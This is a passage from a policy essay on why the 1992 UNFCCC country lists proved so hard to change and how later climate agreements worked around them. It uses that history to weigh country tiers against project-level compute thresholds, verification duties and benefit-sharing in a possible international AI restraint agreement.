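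A middle-income country had a reason to volunteer for a target, because the Kyoto Protocol let countries with targets sell emission allowances they did not need. Theresa Sabonis-Helf, who studied Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan in the climate talks, found that all three stood to benefit from such mechanisms and that developed countries encouraged them to take part. Emissions in the former Soviet Union had fallen steeply after 1990, so a target based on the higher level of the early 1990s would probably have left Kazakhstan with allowances to sell.

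Others had reason to be cautious about the same prospect, because a buyer could use those allowances to emit more without any new cut in Kazakhstan. Depledge examined the attempts by Kazakhstan, Turkey and Belarus and blamed the mixed results on onerous procedures, contentious politics and worries about environmental integrity, meaning whether a move would lead to real reductions.

Kazakhstan's notice also did not give it a number in Annex B, and only countries with a number there had allowances to trade. Belarus had a similar problem, since it was in Annex I from the beginning but had no Kyoto target. *Simplifying the Procedures Governing the Accession of a Party to Annex B* (2008), a law journal article, concluded that the procedures took so long that they kept willing countries out in practice. In June 2008 a subsidiary body asked governments to consider whether the procedures needed simplifying,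 and the following year Depledge argued for relaxing those for Annex B.

### Two reviews that have not happened

Article 4.2(d) also requires a different kind of review, in which the parties assess whether the duties of Annex I countries in Articles 4.2(a) and (b) are adequate. The first review took place in 1995 and led to the Kyoto negotiations. The second was due by 31 December 1998, with others to follow at regular intervals until the treaty's aim is met.

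The review concerned countries' duties rather than which countries were listed, but the two questions soon merged. At a preparatory meeting in June 1998, the United States argued that the duties were inadequate partly because too few countries had them. Its delegate wanted to move beyond "the static world created by the Annex I list", according to *Highlights from the meetings of the FCCC Subsidiary Bodies* (1998), a daily record of the talks. The US position had firm support at home, where the Senate had voted unanimously in 1997 against any treaty that set new limits for Annex I countries without also setting limits for developing countries over the same period.

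Venezuela spoke for the G77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries. The bloc wanted the review to cover only what Article 4 mentioned, with no discussion of new commitments for countries outside Annex I. China added that developing countries would not accept such commitments "under any guise". Peru warned that even raising the subject at the next COP would be dangerous for the international community and the environment. Saudi Arabia pointed out that any country that wanted Annex I duties could already volunteer for them.

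The dispute was the same four years later. *What's up for discussion at CoP-8?*, a briefing for the 2002 session by the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group, explains that developing countries took "inadequate" to mean that the industrialised countries had failed to meet their commitments, while developed countries took it as an opening to discuss commitments for everyone else. A finding that the duties were inadequate would have strengthened one reading or the other, so it was safer for both sides to postpone the review.

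The second review is almost 28 years late. The parties have held the item "in abeyance" at 15 sessions in a row, from 2011 to 2026, which means it stays on the agenda but they agree not to discuss it. The item is also hard to remove, because under rule 16 of the draft rules any unfinished item goes automatically onto the next agenda unless the COP decides otherwise, which would also require consensus.

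Russia tried a more direct approach. In a letter of 24 May 2011, it proposed adding a sentence to Article 4.2(f) requiring further reviews of the lists "on a periodic basis, as determined by the Conference of the Parties". Russia argued in UNFCCC's *Proposal from the Russian Federation to amend article 4, paragraph 2 (f)* (2011) that economies and technology had changed since 1992, and that regular updating would be the fairest way to share the burden. Russia also had its own interests. Along with Canada and Japan, it was refusing to join a second round of Kyoto targets while Brazil, China and India produced a growing share of emissions.

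The proposal would only have added a recurring discussion in which governments compared the lists with the latest facts. The new sentence would have come after the words "with the approval of the Party concerned" and left them in place, so a regular review still could not have moved China or South Korea without their agreement. Even so, the proposal faced stricter requirements than a change to the lists, because it would alter the treaty's main text. After adoption, three-quarters of all parties, or 149, would have to ratify it, and it would bind only those that did.

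Russia's item was also held in abeyance at the 2024 and 2025 sessions, according to UNFCCC's *COP30 agenda as adopted* (2025). When COP31 opened in Antalya on 9 November 2026, the parties adopted an agenda with both items marked "held in abeyance", according to UNFCCC's *Agenda as adopted* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), a journalist's note from the hall, describes Russia's proposal as one of two long-standing proposals that "are always ignored".

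### Rules, benefits or loyalty?

The most common explanation for the fixed lists is the amendment procedure. It accounts well for Turkey and Kazakhstan, which wanted to move but could not get the required consensus. The clause about the country's own approval was irrelevant in both cases. But the same procedure allowed changes for Malta, Cyprus and the six countries of 1997. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* reasonably reconciles these cases by arguing that the rules made amendment difficult when the political stakes were high. Any government can veto a change under a consensus rule, but only one that cares enough about the change will do so.

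Talks could drag on even when the stakes were fairly low. In 1998 Iceland asked for an exemption for small economies, where a single new factory could raise national emissions by a large percentage. It defined a small economy as one with less than 0.05% of Annex I emissions in 1990. The EU and Canada asked whether industries would relocate to Iceland, and small island states opposed exemptions before the Kyoto Protocol was in force. Agreement took three years, and the parties capped the exemption at 1.6 million tonnes of CO₂ a year. Only Iceland and Monaco gave notice that they would use it.

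The procedure explains much less about why other countries never asked to move. The more obvious reason is that they benefited from staying outside Annex I, where a country had no Kyoto target, lighter reporting and a claim on climate finance. Singapore and the Gulf states hardly needed the finance, but they would have gained nothing from a target. The cases of Kazakhstan and Turkey also support this explanation. Kazakhstan was the only country without close ties to Europe that volunteered, and it expected to profit. Turkey spent four years trying to shed duties and settled once it was free of the most expensive ones.

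Developed countries, as well as developing ones, resisted changes to the lists, because established members of a group also have benefits to protect. The EU and Australia opposed releasing a fairly large emitter from Annex I just before the first binding targets.

Loyalty to a bloc is harder to separate from self-interest. In *The Opposite of Learning*, Depledge (2006) described the climate regime as "ossifying", meaning that it could no longer take in new information or build trust among negotiators. She attributed this partly to the division between North and South, which had become part of the institution itself, and also to difficult decision rules, deliberate obstruction, the absence of the United States and weak implementation. The 1998 debate fits this account. Peru and China objected to the discussion itself, before anyone had proposed moving a particular country, and a poor country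 that did not fear being reclassified might well join them to keep the bloc together.

Mexico and South Korea are the best test of whether loyalty to the G77 was the main obstacle, because both left the group after joining the OECD in the 1990s. If it was, the obstacle should have weakened when they left, but both kept their non-Annex I status and defended it in the 1997 dispute over Turkey. South Korea accepted an implicit obligation to do more on climate when it joined the OECD in 1996, but it did not join Annex I.

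Like Mexico and South Korea, Malta and Cyprus left the G77 when they joined a group of richer countries, in their case the EU in 2004, but they moved into Annex I within seven years. The main difference is that EU law already limited their emissions, so Annex I added little, while the OECD had no binding limits and Annex I would have been a real burden for Mexico and South Korea. This suggests that the burden mattered more than loyalty to the G77 for countries in a position to move. The evidence is limited to a few cases, and we can infer little from it about China, which has always stayed aligned with the G77 and for which being a developing country is also a matter of identity.

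The three explanations probably apply to different parts of the problem. The consensus rule stopped countries that wanted to move, the benefits of their existing status kept others from asking, and bloc loyalty helped keep the subject off the agenda. The explanations also reinforce one another over time. Once governments attached binding targets to Annex I in 1997, every country outside it had more to lose by joining, and two decades of negotiating as two groups made each side more suspicious of exceptions. Political scientists call this path dependence, in which an early choice becomes harder to reverse because people adapt to it.

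A different amendment rule would therefore have solved only part of the problem. If a simple majority could have amended the lists, Turkey and Kazakhstan might have moved sooner. But countries outside Annex I held most of the votes and were unlikely to use them to give themselves heavier duties. A rule that could move an unwilling country would have needed a test that the parties accepted before they knew which countries it would affect. They had agreed on no such test, and by 1997 it was fairly clear which countries most possible tests would affect.

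### Why the movers were small and European

Almost every successful move was voluntary because the rules hardly allow any other kind. The approval clause and the right of refusal both protect a country that wants to stay where it is. Other governments could still press a country to move, as the EU did with South Korea and Mexico in 1997, but under the climate treaty a firm refusal was enough to end the matter. Such attempts are also possible under other treaties, as a 2023 request to reclassify China under the ozone treaty shows.

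Countries volunteer for a move when it burdens them little or benefits them. For several of the small European states, the benefit was closer ties with the EU. Apart from the two successors to Czechoslovakia, the countries that joined the list were Croatia, Slovenia, Malta and Cyprus, which are all now EU members, and Liechtenstein and Monaco. The last two were already rich, had no real claim to climate finance and would have looked out of place among developing countries.

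Other countries found it easy to agree because the six were small. Together they have fewer than ten million people, so their choice of list made almost no difference to world emissions or to the price of emission allowances. No developing country could reasonably fear that Monaco's promotion would be used as an argument for its own. Turkey and Kazakhstan, neither of which got what it had asked for, were large enough for others to worry about precedents, allowances and lost contributions.

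The procedure therefore worked best in the least important cases. An AI restraint agreement that moved countries only with their consent would tend to produce the same pattern. A state with no large data centre could join the top tier while giving up almost nothing, perhaps to please an ally, but a state building up its capacity to train frontier AI would have the strongest reason to stay in a lower tier.

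## How later climate agreements worked around the lists, and at what cost

Governments hardly altered the 1992 lists, but how much depended on them changed over time. In 1997 governments set binding emission targets for the countries in Annex I. From 2009 they gradually stopped using the lists to decide who should cut emissions, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015 every country sets its own target. The duty to pay for climate action stayed with the developed countries, and governments were still arguing about it when COP31 ended in Antalya in November 2026.

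### Kyoto's binding targets

At the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, governments adopted the Berlin Mandate, which opened talks on numerical emission limits for Annex I countries. The mandate ruled out new commitments for all other countries, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (ENB), which reports on UN environmental talks. Even a rich country outside Annex I therefore knew throughout the negotiation that it would take on no new commitments. This exemption became known as the Berlin "firewall".

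The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 followed the mandate. It set binding limits for 37 countries and the European Union, which had to cut their emissions in 2008–2012 to an average of 5% below 1990 levels. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gives these figures in its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025).

Annex I countries produced about two-thirds of the world's fossil CO₂ in 1990, so the targets as written covered most emissions. But the United States, which produced about a third of the Annex I total, never ratified the protocol. Without the United States, the targets covered a little over 40% of world emissions at 1990 levels, and that share fell each year as emissions grew elsewhere.

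Canada, Japan and Russia then refused targets for a second period, from 2013 to 2020. By the usual estimate, the countries with targets in that period produced only around 15% of world emissions. Governments adopted the second-period targets at Doha in December 2012, but ratification took so long that the targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended. Governments have set no targets under the protocol since.

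### Did the split keep the United States out?

On 25 July 1997, before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate passed a resolution stating its position on the coming treaty by 95 votes to 0, according to ProPublica's legislative record. The resolution, usually called Byrd-Hagel after its main sponsors, was not binding, but a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Clinton administration therefore never submitted the protocol for approval after signing it in 1998.

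The US Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) required a treaty to meet two conditions. It could not put new limits on Annex I countries unless developing countries also took on "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period, and it could not seriously harm the US economy.

The condition on developing countries required only commitments "to limit or reduce" emissions, so a promise by China to slow the growth of its emissions by a set date would probably have been enough. But the Berlin Mandate had already ruled out even that kind of promise.

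The condition on economic harm suggests that senators objected to more than the split. A treaty with Chinese and Indian targets would still have failed if the cuts looked too expensive. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997) on the day of the vote described the resolution as opposing any treaty that would cause serious economic harm. It cited the administration's refusal to publish a formal cost estimate as a sign that Kyoto would cause such harm. China's exemption gave senators who disliked any costly climate policy a convenient argument against the treaty.

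The United States joined the Paris Agreement, which has targets for China and India and no country lists, so removing the split seems to have helped. But the Paris targets are also not legally binding, which is partly why President Obama could join without a Senate vote. Because Paris dropped both the split and binding targets, there is no clean way to tell which change mattered more.

The United States has since left Paris as well. Its second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after the United Nations announced it in *United States of America* (2025), a formal notice to the parties. On 27 February 2026 the United States also gave notice that it was leaving the UNFCCC. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). A later president could bring the country back, and Just Security calls rejoining straightforward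 under international law, but the United States would have to be in the UNFCCC before it could rejoin Paris.

The split was probably enough to stop Kyoto in the Senate, since even senators who wanted a climate treaty voted for the resolution. Removing the split would not have guaranteed US membership, and removing it in later agreements has not kept the United States in. The split also weakened the commitment of countries that had first accepted it. Canada, Japan and Russia were reluctant to accept a second round of targets partly because the United States had none.

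### How governments replaced the lists with pledges

By 2007 governments were negotiating on two tracks. One would extend Kyoto for countries that already had targets, and the other would produce a new agreement under the UNFCCC that included the United States and the large developing countries. Governments gradually settled on the second track.

| Year | Meeting | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Copenhagen | China, India and other developing countries made voluntary pledges on emissions |
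| 2010 | Cancún | The parties' decisions encouraged countries to define their own efforts |
| 2011 | Durban | Governments agreed to negotiate a new deal "applicable to all Parties" |
| 2014 | Lima | The phrase "in the light of different national circumstances" joined the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities |
| 2015 | Paris | Every party took on a duty to set its own target, with no annexes |

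The pledges made at Copenhagen showed that large developing countries would offer something if they could write it themselves, though the conference is usually remembered as a failure. Maljean-Dubois, in the law article *The Paris Agreement* (2016), finds that the Cancún agreements a year later promoted "self-differentiation" and so blurred the line between the two groups of countries.

At Durban, developed countries wanted to update the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to reflect current economic conditions, and developing countries refused. The parties left the principle out of the decision and wrote that the new deal would be "under the Convention", which brought in the principle without naming it. This account comes from *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani 2026). Rajamani, a professor of law at Oxford, was counsel for Vanuatu in the court case described below.

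The principle of different duties for different countries returned at Lima in 2014 with the words about national circumstances attached, shortly after a joint statement by the United States and China. It had seemed finished in 2011, when Rajamani called Durban "the final blow to differentiation in the climate regime".

Both sides could sign the text and claim at home that they had won, because each could read those words its own way. China and India argued that the words changed nothing, since the principle already mentioned capabilities, which change all the time. The United States argued that the words made the categories dynamic, so that a country's duties would grow with its economy.

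The Paris Agreement has no list of countries and does not mention the 1992 annexes. It still uses the terms "developed" and "developing" without defining them, and in practice each country chooses which one fits. Under Article 4, every party must submit a national target, called a nationally determined contribution, and update it with a new one every five years. Each new target should go beyond the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". Developed countries "should continue taking the lead" with economy-wide limits on total emissions, and developing countries are encouraged to move towards such limits over time.

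*Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* makes a good case that this move away from Kyoto was gradual, though it looks abrupt. Kyoto itself set different targets for the listed countries. The EU accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%. Russia and New Zealand only had to hold their emissions steady, and Australia and Iceland could increase theirs by 8% and 10%. These differences made it harder to explain why unlisted countries as different as Singapore and Botswana should have identical duties. The special treatment that Turkey and Iceland won in 2001 also gave other countries a precedent for citing their own circumstances.

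Individual targets existed before Paris, but the article can only suggest that Paris would have been impossible without them. The two agreements also set targets differently. Governments bargained over Kyoto's targets together, and each could refuse to accept its own until others had offered enough, whereas under Paris each government announces its own target.

### What Paris gained and what it gave up

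The gain was wider coverage. Nearly every country, including China, India and the Gulf states, has now submitted at least one target, compared with fewer than 40 under Kyoto. A country's duties can also now grow without governments having to reclassify it. China, for example, can strengthen its target every five years and still call itself a developing country.

In return, governments gave up any agreed division of effort. Under Kyoto, anyone could compare Canada's emissions with Canada's target. Governments must now explain why their targets are "fair and ambitious", but each picks its own measure of fairness, and Rajamani finds that the choices are largely self-serving. Every five years the parties review progress in a "global stocktake", but they may assess only collective progress, and no step in the process determines whether a particular country has offered too little.

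The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) measures the result every year. In its October 2026 report, it estimated that the latest pledges would cut world emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035 if countries carry them out in full, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Even a path that lets warming peak at 1.7–1.8°C before returning to 1.5°C by 2100 requires a 45% cut. The pledges would therefore deliver at most a third of the cut needed, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

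The pledges come closer to meeting the less demanding goal of keeping warming below 2°C, which requires a cut of 24% by 2035. They would deliver roughly half of that cut or a little more. *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a post on the blog Desdemona Despair that reprints UNEP's summary, puts the remaining gap in 2035 at 6 billion tonnes for the 2°C path and 16 billion for the 1.5°C path, compared with world emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025.

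Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the world would warm by about 2.6°C this century if countries fully delivered their pledges, and by about 2.8°C under current policies. Only about two-thirds of countries had submitted new targets, although submitting one every five years is one of the few things the Paris Agreement requires.

Without an agreed division of effort, it is unclear who should close the gap of 16 billion tonnes. The table splits it in two ways, by share of emissions in 2025 and by share of emissions since 1850, using the figures given earlier.

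| Country | Extra cut in 2035 by share of current emissions (billion tonnes) | Extra cut in 2035 by share of emissions since 1850 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4.7 | 2.0–2.4 |
| United States | 1.8 | 2.9–3.2 |
| India | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Under the historical rule, China's share is about half as large and the US share is more than 50% larger. Each government can defend the rule that suits it, and nothing in the Paris Agreement favours either rule. The parties deliberately avoided choosing between them. Rajamani explains that they adopted self-set targets partly because they had never been able to agree on how to share the burden.

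Self-set targets are only partly to blame for the gap. Kyoto's binding targets covered a shrinking share of emissions, and China, India and the United States might not have joined a Paris Agreement with imposed targets. World emissions grew by 0.8% a year after 2016, compared with 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015. Cheap solar and wind power explain part of the slowdown, but UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. The fairest comparison is probably between a weak agreement that nearly every country joined and a stricter one that many large emitters would have refused.

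This trade would be less attractive for an AI restraint agreement. Every country produces emissions, so wide membership matters a lot in climate policy. Frontier AI training takes place in very few countries, and limits announced by 190 governments would achieve little if the two or three that matter set theirs above anything they planned to do. One country with a loose limit could also undo the restraint of the others, whereas a country that misses its climate target adds only its own emissions to the total.

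### Why the old groups survived in climate finance

Under Article 9 of the Paris Agreement, developed countries "shall provide financial resources" to developing countries, continuing their existing obligations under the UNFCCC, and other countries are encouraged to do so voluntarily. The article sets no amounts and does not define "developed", but most governments still treat the 24 entries in Annex II as the countries that must pay. The Green Climate Fund, the main UN fund for climate aid to developing countries, still serves only non-Annex I countries, as Badanova (2025) notes in a post for the Cambridge International Law Journal.

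The lists lasted longer in finance because a transfer needs a payer and a recipient, and a country that accepted the label "developed" would move from recipient to payer. Countries can set emission targets without agreeing on which of them are developed. South Korea could announce a stronger target and keep its developing-country status, but it could not accept a duty to provide finance under Article 9 without giving up its claim to receive it.

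Governments had to confront the dispute at Baku in 2024, when they negotiated a replacement for the goal of $100 billion a year, which developed countries had failed to reach by the 2020 deadline. Developed countries wanted China and the rich Gulf states to join the contributors. China and the Gulf states refused any obligation to contribute, and the wider bloc of developing countries wanted a much larger sum, centered on public money from developed countries.

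The Baku decision set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". It encourages developing countries to contribute voluntarily and states that doing so does not affect their status as developing countries or recipients. Governments may also count all the climate lending of the multilateral development banks, in which China and other developing countries own shares. Some money from outside Annex II can therefore count towards the goal without any country having to accept a new status. India objected immediately after the chair declared the decision adopted, calling the sum far too small.

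China already spends money in this way. Its government said at Baku that it had provided and mobilised more than 177 billion yuan (about $24 billion) for climate projects in other developing countries since 2016. That is roughly $3 billion a year, or 1% of the new goal. The United Arab Emirates pledged $100 million to a UN fund for climate damage in 2023, the same amount as Germany. For China and the Gulf states, the argument is therefore less about whether to pay than about whether payment is a duty. A duty would bring reporting rules and demands for more money, and set a precedent for other parts of the climate talks.

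The strongest argument for widening the group is that South Korea and Saudi Arabia have high incomes and high emissions per person, and that China emits more than any other country. The argument against is that developed countries have a poor record of keeping their own promises, so a wider group could let them pay less. The Baku decision does not prevent this, because it sets a total but does not set any country's share.

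The group of required payers will also lose its largest economy when the US withdrawal from the UNFCCC takes effect in February 2027. Annex II will still list the United States, but only parties to the treaty have a duty to pay. The other 23 members will have to find the money, persuade new contributors to join, or miss the goal.

The final text of COP31 in Antalya satisfied few people on finance. The Turkish and Australian presidency proposed an "Antalya pact" without clear language on cutting fossil fuels or increasing finance. Carbon Brief reports that the EU, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. Many developing countries also criticised the lack of progress on finance and the failure to settle a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation. The parties adopted some smaller decisions, including procedural ones, at what became the longest COP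 in history.

Countries on both sides of the 1992 split rejected the pact. Rich European states and poor, vulnerable ones both wanted more than the text offered. Disagreements over money followed the 1992 split more closely, with developing countries still making demands of developed ones.

An AI restraint agreement that offered poorer states access to chips or funding would probably run into the same difficulty. Governments might be able to set their own limits on training without agreeing on labels for countries, but somebody would still have to decide who supplies the chips and who receives them.

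### The Court's opinion that status "is not static"

In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states are legally obliged to do about climate change. The Court gave its advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. Advisory opinions don't bind governments, but they carry considerable weight, and lawyers are already using this one in national climate cases.

In paragraph 226 the Court held that the words about national circumstances recognise "that the status of a State as developed or developing is not static", and that a country's status depends on an assessment of its current circumstances. This is much closer to the American reading of 2014 than to the Chinese and Indian one. In paragraph 292, on the general duty to prevent serious harm to the environment, the Court added that more is required of states as their economies and capacity grow, so the label "developed"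 or "developing" cannot alone determine how much a state must do.

Developing countries also gained, because the Court held that burdens should reflect both historical and current emissions, as well as capabilities. Governments had never agreed to make past emissions a basis for different duties. Rajamani found only one mention of "historical responsibility" in decisions under the climate treaties, in the Cancún text of 2010. The Mexican presidency drafted that text and presented it in the last hours of the talks as a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

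The Court also described a spectrum, with developed states at one end, the least developed at the other, and countries that have made considerable progress since 1992 in the middle. Some of these middle countries now emit a great deal and are able to do more. Judge Xue Hanqin of China objected that the middle group would contain about 110 countries, compared with 40 developed and 44 least developed ones. She also argued that the group had no basis in the treaties without "specific and credible criteria".

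The objection is partly right, since the Court gave no threshold for entering or leaving the middle group. But it applies equally to the groups Xue preferred because, as Rajamani replies, the treaties have no criteria for "developed" or "developing" either.

More importantly, the Court did not say who makes the assessment. Badanova sets out three possibilities. Governments could decide together, for instance by amending the annexes; each country could label itself, as South Africa suggested to the Court; or a country's status could change automatically when its circumstances do. Argentina told the Court that the 1992 annexes still define the two groups, while Japan called the categories flexible and dynamic.

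All three have obvious problems. Amendment failed for almost every country of any size. Self-labelling leaves the decision to the country with the most to lose from it. Automatic change would need a measured threshold, and there isn't one. Badanova's example is the rule that developed countries must report every two years on the climate finance they expect to provide. If status is dynamic, a country outside Annex I that regularly gives climate money might already be breaking this rule by not reporting, and a country in Annex II that had become poorer might be free to stop, but nobody has the authority to tell either country whether it must report.

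The Court was firmer about the content of targets. It rejected the view that countries may choose any number they like, and held that all targets taken together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The targets clearly fail that test by UNEP's figures, but the test applies to the pledges as a whole and doesn't show which countries' targets are too low.

South Korea is an example of how little has changed in practice. Judged by its current income and emissions, it would very probably count as developed, but no body is responsible for making that assessment, and none is scheduled. If the COP tried to make one, it would need a consensus that included South Korea.

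## Deciding what an AI duty attaches to and what a tier measures

Duties under the climate treaties attach to countries, so governments have to keep arguing about which countries are developed. The drafters of an AI restraint agreement could avoid that argument for their main limit by applying it to every AI project above a certain size, regardless of the host country's status.

Researchers usually measure a project's size by the number of calculations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). They call computing power in general "compute". Under a project threshold, governments might ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas under country tiers they might ban such runs in the United States and China but allow them in India.

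### How existing proposals choose

Most proposals attach duties to AI projects. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals from 2023 onwards and found that most would regulate any model above a compute threshold. The paper also proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, security and management. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and run the most sensitive tests. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to ensure the developer paused. Several other proposals would let an international laboratory train larger models than anyone else, but this treaty has no such exemption.

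The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in California, has published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It sets the same limits for every party, banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. The parties would not have equal power, however, because the United States and China form the initial Executive Council, each with a veto, and their inspectors must approve the larger permitted runs. The draft also treats countries outside the agreement differently, since suppliers would normally have to refuse to sell them AI chips. The only rule that requires a judgement about a particular member covers chip-making equipment. A party that wants this equipment needs the council's consent, which depends on the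 risk that it will divert the equipment or leave the agreement.

Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes a far narrower limit. It would cover only systems that use at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and are demonstrably well beyond the previous state of the art. The proposal is modeled on bank regulation after 2008, when governments agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. The rules would depend on what a system can do, regardless of who built it, and Stauffacher thinks this would make it possible for rivals to negotiate them. In return, poorer countries would get help with access to AI.

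None of these three proposals sets a looser training limit for developing countries. They differ much more in how high they set the limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an early draft for a worldwide moratorium, sets it at 10²¹ FLOP, a millionth of the upper end of Stauffacher's range.

Other authors prefer a framework convention, a broad treaty like the UNFCCC to which governments later add detailed protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, recommend specific duties where states already agree, such as bans on some highly advanced systems, and general ones elsewhere, including a commitment to share benefits. They warn that a single detailed treaty could fix the rules for decades, because treaties are hard to amend. But a framework convention can leave the question of who owes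 what to a protocol, which may simply reuse the parent treaty's country list, as Kyoto did.

Governments could also sort risks by severity. In a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng, Wang and colleagues suggest that technical experts discuss routine risks and senior national leaders discuss the most serious ones. This would determine who attends a meeting, but not who pays for inspections.

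### What an exempt country could do

The main argument against tiers for the core limit is that the banned work would move to whichever country allowed it, and that country would not need a large economy. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about four months on 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a reference, at the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume. They put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so all 10,000 would cost a little over $300 million. Many companies could afford that, and an exempt government would have an obvious reason to invite them.

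The company would not have to move its staff. Scher and colleagues describe a firm in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. These are rough judgements from 2025, but they suggest that even a few exempt countries could defeat the purpose of the limit.

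An exemption may do no harm if the country cannot get the chips, which is plausible for now because one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. But an exemption the country cannot use is hardly a concession, and its government would soon notice. An international laboratory with permission to exceed the limit would be a safer exception, because several governments could supervise it. They would still have to agree on a host country, which would gain chips and expertise.

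The argument for an equal limit is therefore strong, but an equal limit may still be unfair. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, countries could keep using models trained before the agreement, and 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. A country whose companies built some of these would keep its lead, while a country about to train its first would have to stop. Stauffacher expects most nations to reject any agreement that looks like the leaders "pulling up the ladder behind them". Negotiators who want an equal limit would probably have to compensate for it in other parts of the agreement.

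### Which duties still fall on states

Governments would have to enforce a limit on projects, which gives them at least four duties of their own. Each duty could be based on a country's current capability, its ability to pay or its past contribution to the problem.

| Duty | Best basis | What decides the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI chips | Current capability | Number of chip clusters in the country |
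| Hosting inspectors | Current capability | Number and size of data centres |
| Paying for verification | Ability to pay | National income |
| Sharing benefits | Current capability and ability to pay, perhaps also past contribution | Chips, models and money available |

Reporting and inspection hardly need tiers. Scher and colleagues would have each party register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. A country with no clusters would submit an almost empty form. Its duties would grow as it built data centres, without anyone having to reclassify it, which is a big advantage over the climate lists.

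Some of the work, however, is the same for every party. Each would need an agency that looks for unreported chips and keeps in touch with AI researchers, and a small, poor state might not be able to staff one. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal for regional safety institutes to support states that cannot run their own. An income test could determine which countries get this help free.

Inspections could also become unequal in practice. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, facilities that matter for national security could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. This may be the only way to get military data centres into the agreement. But the strongest military powers probably have the most such facilities, and Scher and colleagues admit that different treatment could weaken support if others see it as unfair.

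The same draft makes the members of the Executive Council pay the regular budget, so at first the United States and China would pay all of it. That is simple, and both can afford it. But they would also appoint the director-general and could veto the technical body's decisions, so other governments might doubt that body's independence. Sharing the cost by national income would give more countries a say. It would also charge rich states without an AI industry for inspecting other countries' data centres, which is reasonable if the inspections protect them too.

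Sharing benefits is the hardest duty to allocate because, like climate finance, it needs both providers and recipients. Stauffacher suggests help with adapting open models to local languages and needs, shared regional computing centres and public funding for open models. If the purpose is development, the poorest countries should come first. If the purpose is to compensate countries for restraint, more should go to those that could otherwise have trained frontier models, such as India or Saudi Arabia. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty combined restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology, and Stauffacher notes that many developing countries think the nuclear powers shared too little. Vague promises to all developing countries would probably cause the same resentment.

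### Does historical responsibility carry over to AI?

The argument from past emissions works for climate because CO₂ accumulates. AI seems different, because the danger comes mainly from the newest systems. A weak chatbot from several years ago adds almost nothing to the risk of losing control of a frontier model.

Fast growth in training compute also makes historical data largely redundant. If the world's largest training run becomes four times as large every year, the latest record run accounts for 75% of the operations in all the yearly record runs so far, and the latest two account for about 94%. A count covering only those two years would miss about 6% of the total, whereas an emissions count that starts in 1990 misses at least half. A ranking by cumulative training compute would therefore be close to a ranking by current training compute.

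The case for historical responsibility is that knowledge accumulates even if old models become harmless. Later developers build on earlier methods, such as the transformer, a model design that Scher and colleagues credit with cutting the compute needed about sevenfold. Developers also cannot recall a model once they have published it. The countries that started first have profited from years of unrestricted development, and an equal limit would preserve part of their advantage. On this view they should pay more, just as developed countries should under the UNFCCC.

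Each answer is right for a different duty. Past contribution is a poor guide to where inspectors should go, because today's danger depends on today's chips and models, but it is a better reason to ask a country for money. Choosing between past contribution and ability to pay would make little difference for the United States, which is rich, a leader in AI and an early developer. It would matter more for a rich newcomer such as the United Arab Emirates, which would owe a lot by ability to pay and much less by past contribution.

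Governments would also have to decide how to count each country's past contribution to AI risk. A method might come from a researcher who studied in one country and worked for a company from a second, and a developer in a third might use it to train a dangerous model. Assigning responsibility for that model would be harder than adding up emissions from power stations. Ability to pay is much easier to measure, and using it would make most of the same countries pay, so it is probably the better rule for a first agreement.

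### How each measure of capability misleads

For duties that depend on current capability, drafters need a way to measure it. There are at least six candidates.

| Measure | What it counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Compute hosted | AI chips inside the country | A foreign company may own and use them |
| Compute owned or rented abroad | Chips that the country's companies and agencies use elsewhere | Outsiders can rarely see the contracts |
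| Largest training run | Operations in the biggest run by a developer from the country | Better methods achieve more with fewer operations |
| Tested model capability | Results of the country's best models on agreed tests | Results change with the method of testing |
| Investment | Money spent on AI | Private figures leave out state spending |
| Talent | AI researchers and engineers in the country | People move, and a few matter far more than the rest |

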